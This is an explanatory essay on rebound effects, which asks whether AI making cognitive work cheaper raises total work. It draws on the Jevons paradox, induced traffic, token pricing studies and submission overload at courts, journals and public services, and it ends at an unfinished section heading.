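# Induced demand and rebound effects when AI makes cognitive work nearly free

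## What are rebound effects and induced demand, and how large have they been?

A rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that disappears because people do more of the activity that has become more efficient. The term comes from energy economics, where the usual example is a driver who buys a car that burns less fuel and then drives it further. The same can happen with cognitive work. A tenant whose landlord kept a $900 deposit used to have to spend several evenings on unfamiliar forms to draft a court complaint, or pay a lawyer more than the deposit, so giving up was often sensible. A chatbot now produces a usable draft in minutes. Each complaint takes much less time, but the total time spent on complaints may have fallen or risen, depending on how many tenants who used to give up now file.

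The tenants who gave up are an example of latent demand, meaning wants that go unmet because acting on them costs too much. Transport researchers use the term for journeys. According to KiM (2015), the Dutch institute for transport policy analysis, a journey stays latent while its expected benefits do not outweigh its costs to the traveller, and a new road that saves time leads people to make some of these journeys. Induced demand is the extra use that results when capacity grows or the cost of use falls.

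The amount of extra use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people want when the price changes by 1 percent. Economists often drop the minus sign, so an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 percent price cut raises demand by 0.5 percent. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that is lost to extra use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. If a more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but the owner runs it more and uses 1 extra kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10 percent. A rebound above 100 percent, called backfire or the Jevons paradox, leaves total use higher than before the improvement.

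### Jevons and the coal supply

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. A common response to fears that coal would run out was that such improvements would make the supply last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He reasoned that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it, until the growth in the number of furnaces more than offsets the saving in each. Where that failed to happen within one trade, Jevons expected its progress to stimulate other trades that also burned coal.

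In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Iron output must have grown roughly thirtyfold. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and in Jevons's words "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In less than a century after 1769, engineers raised the work an engine did per bushel of coal at least tenfold, and steam power spread to mines, waterworks and factories that could not have afforded the older engines.

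Jevons thought the principle applied well beyond coal. He drew a parallel with labour, where new machinery puts people out of work for a time but demand for the cheaper product eventually increases employment. Seamstresses, for example, had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived. He made an exception for households, which burned up to a third of the coal, and accepted that most of the coal saved in the home would be left for later generations.

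The Scottish numbers are weak evidence of cause and effect because they simply compare before and after, over decades when railways and a growing population would have increased demand for iron anyway. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated". *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes this verdict but still treats the paradox as a pioneering insight of ecological economics.

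The argument returned after the oil crises of the 1970s, when the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes asserted that energy efficiency might raise energy consumption. If they were right, conservation policy could make global warming worse. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) showed that standard growth theory allows this outcome, known as backfire, under fairly reasonable conditions, but did not prove that it occurs. The outcome depends heavily on how easily producers can substitute energy for labour and capital. Saunders also found that better use of labour or capital can raise energy consumption even if energy efficiency does not change.

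### The elasticity rule

Jevons's multiplication leads to a simple rule. Write h for the hours that one task takes, and suppose that the price of a task falls in step with h, as it would if labour were the only cost and competition passed the whole saving on to buyers. Suppose too that demand has a constant elasticity, ε. The number of tasks, Q, is then proportional to h^(−ε), and total hours are

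H = h × Q, which is proportional to h^(1 − ε).

When hours per task fall, total hours also fall if ε is below 1, because the exponent is positive, and rise if ε is above 1, because the exponent is negative. If ε is exactly 1, total hours stay the same because the increase in tasks offsets the time saved on each.

If the time per task falls by 90 percent, from ten hours to one, the number of tasks grows by a factor of 10^ε and total hours change by a factor of 10^ε/10.

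| Elasticity | Tasks (old level = 1) | Total hours (old level = 1) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 | 2.0 | 211% |

Suppose 100 tasks take 1,000 hours, and the time per task then falls from ten hours to one. At an elasticity of 0.7, people complete about 500 tasks in 500 hours. At 1.3, they complete about 2,000 tasks in 2,000 hours. Only the higher elasticity produces backfire, but the number of finished tasks rises sharply in both cases, and so does the workload of anyone who has to read them.

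For small improvements, the rebound approximately equals the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.5 cancels half of the saving. This approximation fails for a tenfold change, as the row for 0.7 shows.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Economists estimate elasticities from modest price changes, but demand may run out, or entirely new uses may appear, long before a price has fallen by 90 percent. Labour is also seldom the whole price. Suppose half of what the tenant pays is a court fee, which AI does not reduce. A 90 percent cut in the cost of drafting then lowers the full price by only 45 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, the number of complaints slightly more than doubles, and total drafting time falls by 78 percent.

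### How large energy rebounds have been

Most measured energy rebounds fall well short of backfire. Economists usually estimate them indirectly. A driver's fuel cost per kilometre depends on the fuel price and the car's efficiency, so researchers measure how driving responds to fuel prices and assume that people would respond to a more efficient car in the same way. Gillingham and colleagues selected studies with stronger designs, such as experiments and data that follow the same places or households over time. The elasticities for driving, gasoline and household electricity in rich countries generally lay between 0.05 and 0.40. This implies a direct rebound, meaning extra use of the improved product itself, of 5 to 40 percent, with most studies between 5 and 25 percent.

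The response differs between places and periods. The short-run elasticity for American gasoline was 0.21 to 0.34 in the late 1970s and fell to between 0.03 and 0.08 by 2001–2006. One German study of driving found 0.46. The response is less certain for heating and other home energy uses, because the evidence is old and the estimates for most of them range widely, as *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007) found in a review for the UK Energy Research Centre. People also may not respond to a more efficient car as they do to cheaper fuel, since some studies find a weaker response to efficiency and others a stronger one.

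Experiments and subsidy programmes give more direct evidence, but it can be hard to isolate the effect of efficiency. When researchers gave households efficient washing machines, the households washed only a little more, with an elasticity of 0.06. In Mexico, however, a scheme that paid people to replace old appliances cut electricity use by just 7 percent for refrigerators and raised it for air conditioners. The increase could be backfire, but it could also reflect larger or quieter machines, or the money the households received. Gillingham and colleagues therefore separate a pure efficiency gain from one that comes with other changes to the product. The same caution applies to AI drafting, which changes the document as well as the time it takes.

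People also spend the money they save on fuel on other things that use energy. In one example from Sorrell (2011), lower gasoline bills lead to a holiday in Spain. In another, on the producers' side, cheaper steel makes cars cheaper, which leads to more car travel. Gillingham and colleagues put the rebound for consumers at 20 to 40 percent in most cases, including the effect of spending savings on other things.

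The main dispute is over economy-wide rebound. Part of this rebound works through prices. If American cars need less oil, the world price of oil falls and buyers elsewhere use more. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that this offsets 20 to 30 percent of the oil saved, though the figure could reach 76 percent if oil supply responds very little to price. It cannot reach 100 percent, because the price falls only if total demand has fallen.

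Backfire therefore has to come through growth. Jevons argued that efficiency makes industries more profitable, leads to further inventions and enlarges the economy. The evidence for this is poor, because energy use and energy efficiency have both risen for a century and nobody can observe what energy use would have been without the efficiency gains. Simulations of the British economy have produced everything from negative rebound to large backfire, depending on their assumptions. Gillingham and colleagues similarly criticise Saunders's simplest model for assuming that energy-intensive goods substitute perfectly for other goods, which makes backfire possible by construction. A model that required fixed proportions of energy, labour and capital would show no rebound.

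They guess that total rebound seldom exceeds 60 percent, with roughly 30 percentage points coming from consumers, 25 from energy prices and 5 from growth. The growth figure is the weakest, since it rests largely on the intuition that energy complements other inputs more than it replaces them. That intuition is plausible for refrigerators but less reliable for something like the steam engine, where a tenfold improvement opened up whole new uses. The lack of proof that backfire occurs in such cases does not rule it out.

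### How large induced traffic has been

The rebound has been much larger for traffic on big roads. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) compared the extent of interstate highways with the distance vehicles travelled on them in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Causation can run both ways, because planners may build roads where they expect traffic to grow or to prop up declining cities. Either practice would distort a simple comparison.

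Duranton and Turner used three methods to estimate how driving responds to road capacity. Comparing cities, with controls for population and geography, gave an elasticity of 0.86, meaning that 10 percent more lane-kilometres went with 8.6 percent more driving. Comparing changes within cities from one decade to the next gave 1.00. The third method used a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the 1898 railway network and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. These predict where highways run today, but are very unlikely to have been chosen in anticipation of driving in the 1990s. This method gave 1.03, which they regard as the most defensible figure. The explorers' routes alone gave 0.75, with a wide margin of error.

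An elasticity of about 1 means that a lane of highway ends up as busy as it was before the expansion. Duranton and Turner attributed 19 to 29 percent of the new traffic to trucks and other commercial vehicles, 9 to 39 percent to extra driving by households, and 5 to 21 percent to people moving to the area. Diversion from other roads explained at most a tenth, so most of the traffic was new to the city's roads.

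Later studies support the general pattern, but their estimates of its strength differ. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, studied 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005 and again found that highway expansion brought so much new traffic that it did not solve congestion. The effect was considerably smaller in cities that charged for road use. KiM (2014) suggested a much lower average for the Netherlands, where 10 percent more lane length brought 3 to 5 percent more car use over five years. Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used Dutch road detector data and found that widenings cut travel times substantially for six years, despite strong growth in traffic.

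The Dutch results seem less contradictory given that five or six years is a short time for people to change homes or jobs, or for businesses to relocate. The question still matters in practice in California, where Caltrans, the state transport department, bases its environmental reviews on elasticities of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. *Re-Examining Induced Travel in California*, a University of California (UC ITS) project that began in August 2025, set out to check whether population and economic activity explain more of the extra driving than the roads do.

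### Why traffic comes back more fully than energy use

The figures differ partly because the energy elasticities measure responses to price, while the road elasticity measures a response to capacity and so should not be put into the rule above as ε = 1. On a busy road, travel time plays the role of price. A new lane cuts travel time, and drivers join until the trip is barely worth making for the last of them, by which point most of the time saving has gone. In the working-paper version of their study, Duranton and Turner estimated that a city's demand for driving is very elastic, so a slight gain in speed is enough to fill the lane.

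The studies also differ in what they cover. Most reliable energy estimates cover the short or medium run, when households still have the same homes and jobs. The road study covers two decades and counts driving by newcomers and freight companies as well as existing residents, including some that would otherwise have taken place in another city. Many uses of energy also have a natural limit, since a room needs only so much cooling, however cheap it becomes.

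Extra use isn't bad in itself. Gillingham and colleagues count rebound as a benefit of efficiency unless the harm to others outweighs the value people get from the additional cooling or driving. A factory owner in Jevons's day paid for the coal he used. A driver pays for fuel and sits in the same traffic as everyone else. Each car still delays others and pollutes the air, but once a road is slow enough, some people decide not to drive. A submission, meaning anything people send to an institution for someone there to assess, splits the work between the sender and the institution. AI has reduced the effort a tenant needs to draft a complaint, but the clerk and the judge still have to read it, and the tenant doesn't factor in their time when deciding whether to send it.

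## Has cheaper AI raised the total amount of cognitive work?

The answer depends on whether cognitive work is measured in tokens, tasks or hours. Tokens are the short chunks of text, often a few characters long, that AI companies use to measure and sell what their models read and write. A task is a finished piece of work, such as a contract review or a software repair, and hours are the time people spend on tasks.

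Suppose an analyst writes ten market summaries a week at three hours each, and AI cuts the time to one hour each, which should save 20 hours a week. If clients then ask for 20 summaries, the number of tasks doubles but hours fall from 30 to 20, a rebound of 50 percent. If they ask for 40, hours rise to 40 and the rebound is 150 percent. An AI system that rereads every source before answering could triple the number of tokens used without changing the number of summaries or the hours.

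### Token prices and token use

AI of a given quality has become far cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The pace depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

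The average price buyers pay per token has fallen much more slowly than list prices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed weekly prices and sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. With capability, speed and other features held constant, list prices fell 71 percent a year, but the average price developers paid per token fell only 17 percent because they kept moving to better models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that list prices halved in 1.1 years for the cheapest group of models and in 1.55 years for the middle group, but showed no clear trend for flagship models. However, Du sorted models into these groups partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap would drop out of its group.

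Token use grew rapidly over the same period. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its customers switch models unusually easily, but its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products.

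This growth would count as backfire only if the fall in price also raised the total computing power or money spent on the tokens.

### How much of the growth came from price?

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI range from almost zero to slightly above one. The lowest comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *State of AI* compared models and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet people used it about 50 percent more. Qwen 2 7B cost a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but had less than a thousandth of its use.

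Aubakirova and colleagues still see "some evidence" of a Jevons paradox among models that are both capable and very cheap, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Developers built these models into many products, gave them longer inputs and ran them more often. The researchers did not test whether low prices caused this. Their overall elasticity estimate is also probably too low, because expensive models tend to be better and a simple price comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality.

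When Zhang and colleagues held capability constant, a 1 percent lower price was associated with an increase of about 0.7 percent in a model's share of tokens. That figure measures competition between models, so the increase may come entirely from rivals' share. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to estimate preliminary short-run elasticities just above one. They concluded that this leaves limited scope for a Jevons paradox. With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, a tenfold price cut would multiply token use by 12.6 but raise spending by only 26 percent.

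By a rough calculation, such an elasticity can explain little of OpenRouter's growth. At 71 percent a year, quality-adjusted prices fell about 27-fold between February 2024 and October 2026. With an elasticity of 1.1, that would raise use 38-fold, but use actually rose 14,000-fold. Falling prices could account for all of that growth only if the elasticity were close to 3. That isn't impossible, since short-run estimates miss slower adjustments, such as a company redesigning its product around AI. But much of the growth probably came from first-time AI users, developers who joined the platform, and new models that could do things earlier ones couldn't.

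The models people used also became more capable. Their median capability score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Developers may use a better model more even if the price stays the same, and token counts cannot separate this effect from a response to price.

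### More tokens per task

AI agents, which work through a job in many steps and call on other software, have made token counts an even less reliable measure of the number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume in March was 27 trillion tokens, so the volume grew about sixfold by October. If every request on the platform had lengthened as much as those from coding agents, the number of requests would only have doubled. The number of requests doesn't measure the number of tasks either, since an agent may make dozens of requests to fix one bug.

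Zhang and colleagues tried to measure whether cheaper tokens lead developers to use more of them per request, but could not establish even the direction of the effect. By one method, a 1 percent price cut raised the tokens per request by 0.12 percent, and by another it lowered them by 0.19 percent. Developers send their most complicated jobs to the most capable models, which tend to cost more, and this obscures any tendency to use fewer tokens when they are expensive.

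Computing power is the closest equivalent to Jevons's coal, and the total amount has clearly risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Spending has risen too. The revenue figures that Zhang and colleagues cite imply that OpenAI's sales roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's grew more than fourfold.

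Total use of computing has therefore risen as AI has come to use it more efficiently, but as with Scottish iron, this does not show that the efficiency caused the rise. To show backfire, a researcher would need to know how much computing people would have bought if AI had improved in quality without becoming more efficient, and nobody has measured that.

### What people do with the time they save

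The best-known evidence that AI intensifies human work comes from *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months of 2025. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without anyone asking them to. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then spent more of their time reviewing and correcting code that colleagues had produced with AI.

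These accounts explain how saved time can disappear, but we can't tell how often it does from a single company without a comparison group. Dillon and colleagues found a different pattern in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a large experiment in which a random selection of more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms got access to an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks.

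The two results are compatible. In the experiment, individuals received the tool while many of their colleagues worked as before, so managers had little reason to reorganise the work. The tool also mostly sped up tasks people already did. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, AI let employees attempt work that other people used to do, which creates new tasks and more checking.

The largest study using payroll records comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. Most spent the saved time on other work, and fewer than one in ten took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8 percent of workers, including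 some who did not use them, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. Yet recorded hours and earnings barely changed, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

An unchanged working week is weak evidence about the demand for labour, because employment contracts usually fix hours in advance. An employee with a 37-hour contract who saves an hour on reports will normally spend it on other work. If there is less work overall, the employer is more likely to hire fewer people than to shorten everyone's hours, and a fall in hiring takes longer to show up. The Danish surveys also predate the spread of capable agents, so they cannot rule out larger effects since then.

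There are some signs of longer hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, including after the release of ChatGPT. But exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether the worker used it. Office jobs are also among the most exposed, and the pandemic changed their hours for reasons unrelated to AI.

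Together, these studies suggest a large rebound within the working day, because people put most of the time they save into more work or into checking. None of them shows backfire in total human hours.

### Will lawyers have more work?

In an August 2026 essay for the NYU Law Review Forum, Chang argues that AI will expand legal work. This is plausible because law has so much latent demand, including from tenants who give up on their deposits and small firms that sign contracts no lawyer has read. Cheaper legal help should therefore lead to more advice, contracts and claims, but it is less certain to lead to more hours for lawyers.

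Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to review a contract, and AI cuts this to two. Total hours stay the same only if clients ask for five times as many reviews. Under the elasticity rule, that takes an elasticity of 1 if the price falls by the full 80 percent. But firms may keep part of the saving, or have other costs that do not fall. If the price only halves, the elasticity has to be about 2.3. If the price falls by 20 percent, the elasticity has to be above 7, which is hard to believe for almost any service.

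The case for falling demand becomes stronger as AI improves. Jevons's furnaces always needed some coal for each ton of iron, but legal work may not always need some of a lawyer's time. If a review needed only one minute of a lawyer's time, clients would have to order 600 times as many reviews to keep lawyers equally busy, and businesses do not have that many contracts. Clients may also stop using a lawyer altogether. When a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter, the number of legal documents rises, but the tenant's side does not pay for any more of a lawyer's time.

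Some parts of the job, such as negotiating a settlement, appearing in court and taking responsibility for advice, may be hard to automate because clients want a person or the law requires one. If these tasks take two hours per case, the time per case can't fall below two hours, and each additional case adds at least two hours of work. Chang's prediction is most plausible for this kind of work, and least plausible for routine drafting that clients can do themselves. How long these limits last also matters, since a task that needs a lawyer in 2026 may not need one a few years later.

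Lawyers may also gain work when other people write more legal documents. A landlord who receives ten legal letters from tenants instead of two has to decide which have merit, and may pay a lawyer to answer them. This demand arises because letters have become easier for tenants to write, and it would arise even if legal advice got no cheaper for the landlord.

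## When does cheaper writing overwhelm the people who must read it?

A landlord who gets ten letters instead of two has five times as much to read, even if tenants as a group now spend fewer hours writing. The same is true of any receiver, the person or institution that must assess submissions. Under the elasticity rule, if the time needed to write a document falls by 90 percent and the elasticity is 0.7, senders produce five times as many documents in half the total hours. The receiver's work then grows fivefold if each document takes as long to read as before.

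Write r for the time it takes to read one submission. The receiver's load is

R = r × Q, which is proportional to r × h^(−ε).

If reading time per submission stays the same, the receiver's load rises as writing time per submission falls, at any elasticity above zero. A Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1, but it concerns the total hours senders spend writing, so a receiver can be overloaded without one. If writing time per submission falls tenfold, the load doubles at an elasticity of 0.3. At 0.7, the receiver would have to cut reading time per submission by 80 percent to keep up.

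AI can also make each submission slower to read. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) distinguish growth in the number of requests from growth in their complexity, such as longer complaint letters. Five times as many letters, each taking twice as long to read, would mean ten times the work. Duplicates may become harder to spot too, because a sender can easily produce several versions of the same work that simple similarity checks fail to match (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, 2026).

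Many institutions never had to plan for more writing than they could read, because the effort of writing kept volume down. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many of them came from AI. Until it reopened, honest writers could not submit either.

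### Who decides to submit

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will submit if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize and c is the cost of submitting. AI mainly lowers c, although a better-argued application may also have a higher p.

Suppose there are 100 strong candidates, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and 400 weak ones, each with a 5 percent chance. The prize is worth $2,000, and the receiver can assess 200 submissions a month. Before the cost of submitting, a strong candidate can expect to gain $1,000 and a weak one $100. If submitting costs $300, only the strong candidates submit, and the receiver has capacity to spare. If the cost falls to $50, all 500 submit.

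As the cost of submitting falls from $300 to $100, nobody new submits, but just below $100, 400 more people do so at once. Real candidates differ more gradually, so the jump would be less abrupt. Still, an institution that saw little change when submitting became slightly easier cannot assume that the next fall in cost will have as little effect.

Some of the extra work is worthwhile. If the receiver could assess everyone, 20 of the weak candidates would succeed, and they might include people with valid claims who used to give up. But finding those 20 would take 400 assessments, or 20 per success, compared with two per success among the strong candidates.

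So far we have assumed fixed chances of success, which is unrealistic when 500 people compete for 200 assessments. Suppose the receiver picks 200 submissions at random and rejects the rest unread. With 500 submissions, a weak candidate's chance falls from 5 to 2 percent. That chance is worth $40, less than the $50 cost, so some weak candidates stay out. Submissions settle at about 400, where a weak candidate's chance is 2.5 percent and the expected gain equals the cost.

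| Situation | Submissions | Assessed | Strong successes | Weak successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of $300 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Cost of $50, everyone assessed | 500 | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Cost of $50, 200 assessed at random | 400 | 200 | 25 | 7 or 8 |

Overload discourages some people from submitting, but not nearly enough to restore the earlier conditions. The receiver does twice as much work as it did at $300, and half of the strong candidates who used to succeed now fail because nobody reads their submissions.

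More submissions also lower candidates' chances when the number of prizes is fixed. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, model a top journal that has limited places and must raise its standard when more authors submit. If the receiver in the example had only 50 prizes, and everyone's chances fell in proportion, a weak candidate would have a chance of about 3.6 percent, worth $71, so all 500 would still submit. A higher standard would probably hurt weak candidates more than strong ones, but none would stay out unless their chance fell below 2.5 percent. A court, by contrast, has no fixed number of judgments to award, so a valid claim doesn't become less valid because others file.

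These adjustments depend on people knowing their chances. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a major computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70 percent chance of acceptance. The conference accepted about 25 percent of papers. A weak candidate who believed their chance was 20 percent rather than 5 percent would submit even at the old cost of $300.

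The example also allows each person only one submission. At $50 a try, a weak candidate who expects to gain $100 from each attempt has reason to send several. There are signs of this on arXiv, the main site where mathematicians post papers before publication. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The number of mathematics authors with at least five papers rose 82 percent, and the number with at least ten rose 170 percent. AI is a plausible cause, but the author counts alone can't separate its effect from those of other changes.

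Few people calculate their chances this carefully, and some avoid claiming benefits out of shame or frustration. But Schmitz and colleagues think the rule often describes whole populations well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, for example, reports rose by 33 percent. Chatbots can ease several burdens at once, since they explain the rules, help people work out whether they qualify and draft the text.

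Schmitz and colleagues also looked for surges in 12 countries and found 84 that credible sources blamed on AI, including 58 blamed on it by officials. In almost all of these cases, people appeared to use AI to write text and to handle the rest of the process themselves. The search shows that the complaint is widespread, but not how much of the growth AI caused, because the researchers included only surges already attributed to AI. Only some of the surges in the 12 services whose volumes they plotted began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

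### Delays grow fastest near full capacity

How long a submission waits depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. In the simplest model of a queue,

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If readers can handle 200 submissions a month and 100 arrive, the average time from arrival to finished reading is about seven hours. Increasing arrivals by 90 percent, to 190 a month, makes that time ten times longer, or three days. Another nine submissions a month make it ten times longer again, a full month.

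The formula describes a single queue in which submissions arrive at random and some take longer to assess than others. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) uses it as a convenient approximation for journals, and the paper's results require only that delay grows as the gap between capacity and arrivals shrinks. When submissions arrive faster than the receiver can assess them, the wait keeps growing. If 400 submissions arrive each month and the receiver can assess 200, the backlog after a year is 2,400 submissions, which is another year's work.

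Spare capacity therefore matters as much as the size of the surge. Schmitz and colleagues say that many public services have little of it because their budgets are tight or the law requires them to keep overheads low. Some governments tolerate complicated procedures, or keep them on purpose, because the complexity holds down the number of claims.

Delay also changes who submits. In Bichler and Gopal's model, low-value papers lengthen the queue, and some authors with genuine work go elsewhere because publication isn't worth the wait. People who mass-produce papers have no such reason to leave, because in the model waiting doesn't hurt them. As genuine authors leave, low-value work makes up a larger share of what the journal publishes, and acceptance becomes worth less to those who remain.

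Bichler and Gopal show that this can end in a sudden collapse of genuine submissions. In their numerical example, scaled to 100 potential genuine authors and a journal with capacity for 150 papers, 97 genuine authors submit when there are 10 low-value papers and 73 submit when there are 40. Once the number of low-value papers passes about 68, genuine submissions drop from 29 to zero. The example is extreme because reviewers approve low-value papers as often as genuine ones. If they never approved any low-value papers, the journal would still have delays, but genuine submissions would not suddenly collapse.

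### Good writing stops being a useful signal

Readers have often used the effort behind a submission to decide whether to read it closely. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how such a signal can work, using education as his main example. An employer cannot see ability directly, but if a qualification takes less able people more effort, it may be worth getting only for the more able. The employer can then learn something about an applicant's ability from the qualification.

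The same logic applies to a tailored letter. Suppose it takes a well-suited applicant two hours and a poorly suited one ten hours, because the second has little relevant experience to describe. If the improved chance of an interview is worth five hours of work, only the first applicant writes the letter. AI then cuts both times by 90 percent, to 12 minutes and one hour. The poorly suited applicant still needs five times as long, but the letter is now worthwhile for both, so it no longer helps the employer choose between them. Real job applications provide some evidence of this.

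The receiver can respond by reading more or by relying on something else, such as the sender's reputation. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models this choice for readers of research papers. It defines an author's reputation as the probability that one of their papers is correct. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They check when the expected benefit of a correct result and the expected damage from a wrong one each outweigh the effort of checking.

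In a simple model, readers gain 1 from using a correct result, lose 2 from using a wrong one, and give up 0.2 to check a paper. They ignore authors whose reputation suggests less than a 20 percent chance of being right, trust those above 90 percent and check the rest. Easier writing brings more papers, but the total attention available for checking stays fixed, so checking any one paper means giving up more elsewhere. When that loss reaches 0.5, readers check only authors between 50 and 75 percent. As the effort of writing falls towards zero, the range shrinks towards a single point at 67 percent. Readers still check the same number of papers, but the share they check falls towards zero. They end up ignoring newcomers and using established authors' work without checking it.

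Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 percent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, and 65 percent did when it carried only a junior co-author's name. This supports the idea that referees rely on reputation, but it doesn't show that they rely on it more when they are busy. The model probably exaggerates the effect, because its readers learn nothing about a paper unless they check it fully, whereas real readers may learn a lot from a few minutes with the abstract. Reputations in the model are also fixed, so an unknown author cannot build one.

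Bichler and Gopal show that when AI makes papers easier to polish and reviewers continue to reward polish, authors may spend more time on presentation and less on substance. This happens only while presentation and research compete for the author's time, so the effect disappears once AI does all the polishing at the push of a button.

### Hurried review attracts weaker work

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models a feedback loop. In the model, researchers know roughly how good their papers are, and they submit to the top journal if their chance of acceptance times the reward outweighs the burden of submitting. When more papers arrive, editors must ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones. Reviews become less accurate, so acceptance depends more on luck, and researchers with weaker papers have more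 reason to submit.

In the earlier example, the 400 weak candidates stay out when submitting costs $150 because they expect to gain only $100. Suppose a temporary surge forces the receiver to hurry, so that a weak candidate's chance rises from 5 to 10 percent and a strong one's falls from 50 to 40 percent. The weak candidates can now expect to gain $200, so all of them submit even though the cost has not changed. Their submissions keep the receiver busy after the surge has passed.

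Bergstrom and Gross were mainly concerned with the growing career rewards of publishing in top journals, but their model applies equally to cheaper writing. Only the ratio of reward to cost matters in the model, so cutting the cost to a tenth has the same effect as making the reward ten times larger.

Bergstrom and Gross think that, under reasonable assumptions, the loop is unlikely to continue until every author submits every paper, although in principle it could. Each round usually adds fewer submissions than the one before, and submissions settle at a higher level. They also expect a temporary surge to take longer to fade, because reviews stay less accurate for a while and keep attracting weaker papers.

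Having several journals adds to reviewers' load, because an author rejected by one journal can submit the same paper to another, where new reviewers have to read it. Inaccurate reviews encourage resubmission, since they make a rejection weaker evidence of the paper's quality. Editors can protect their reviewers through desk rejection, which means turning a paper down without sending it out for review. In the model, a single journal that does this well benefits authors, readers and reviewers. But journals that share reviewers will probably desk-reject too few papers, since each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests, while tiring out the reviewers hurts all of the journals.

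The main limitation is that the quality of each paper is fixed from the start. Authors cannot respond to careless reviews by writing worse papers, which would strengthen the loop, or use the time AI saves them to write better ones, which might weaken it.

### Achim's verification bottleneck

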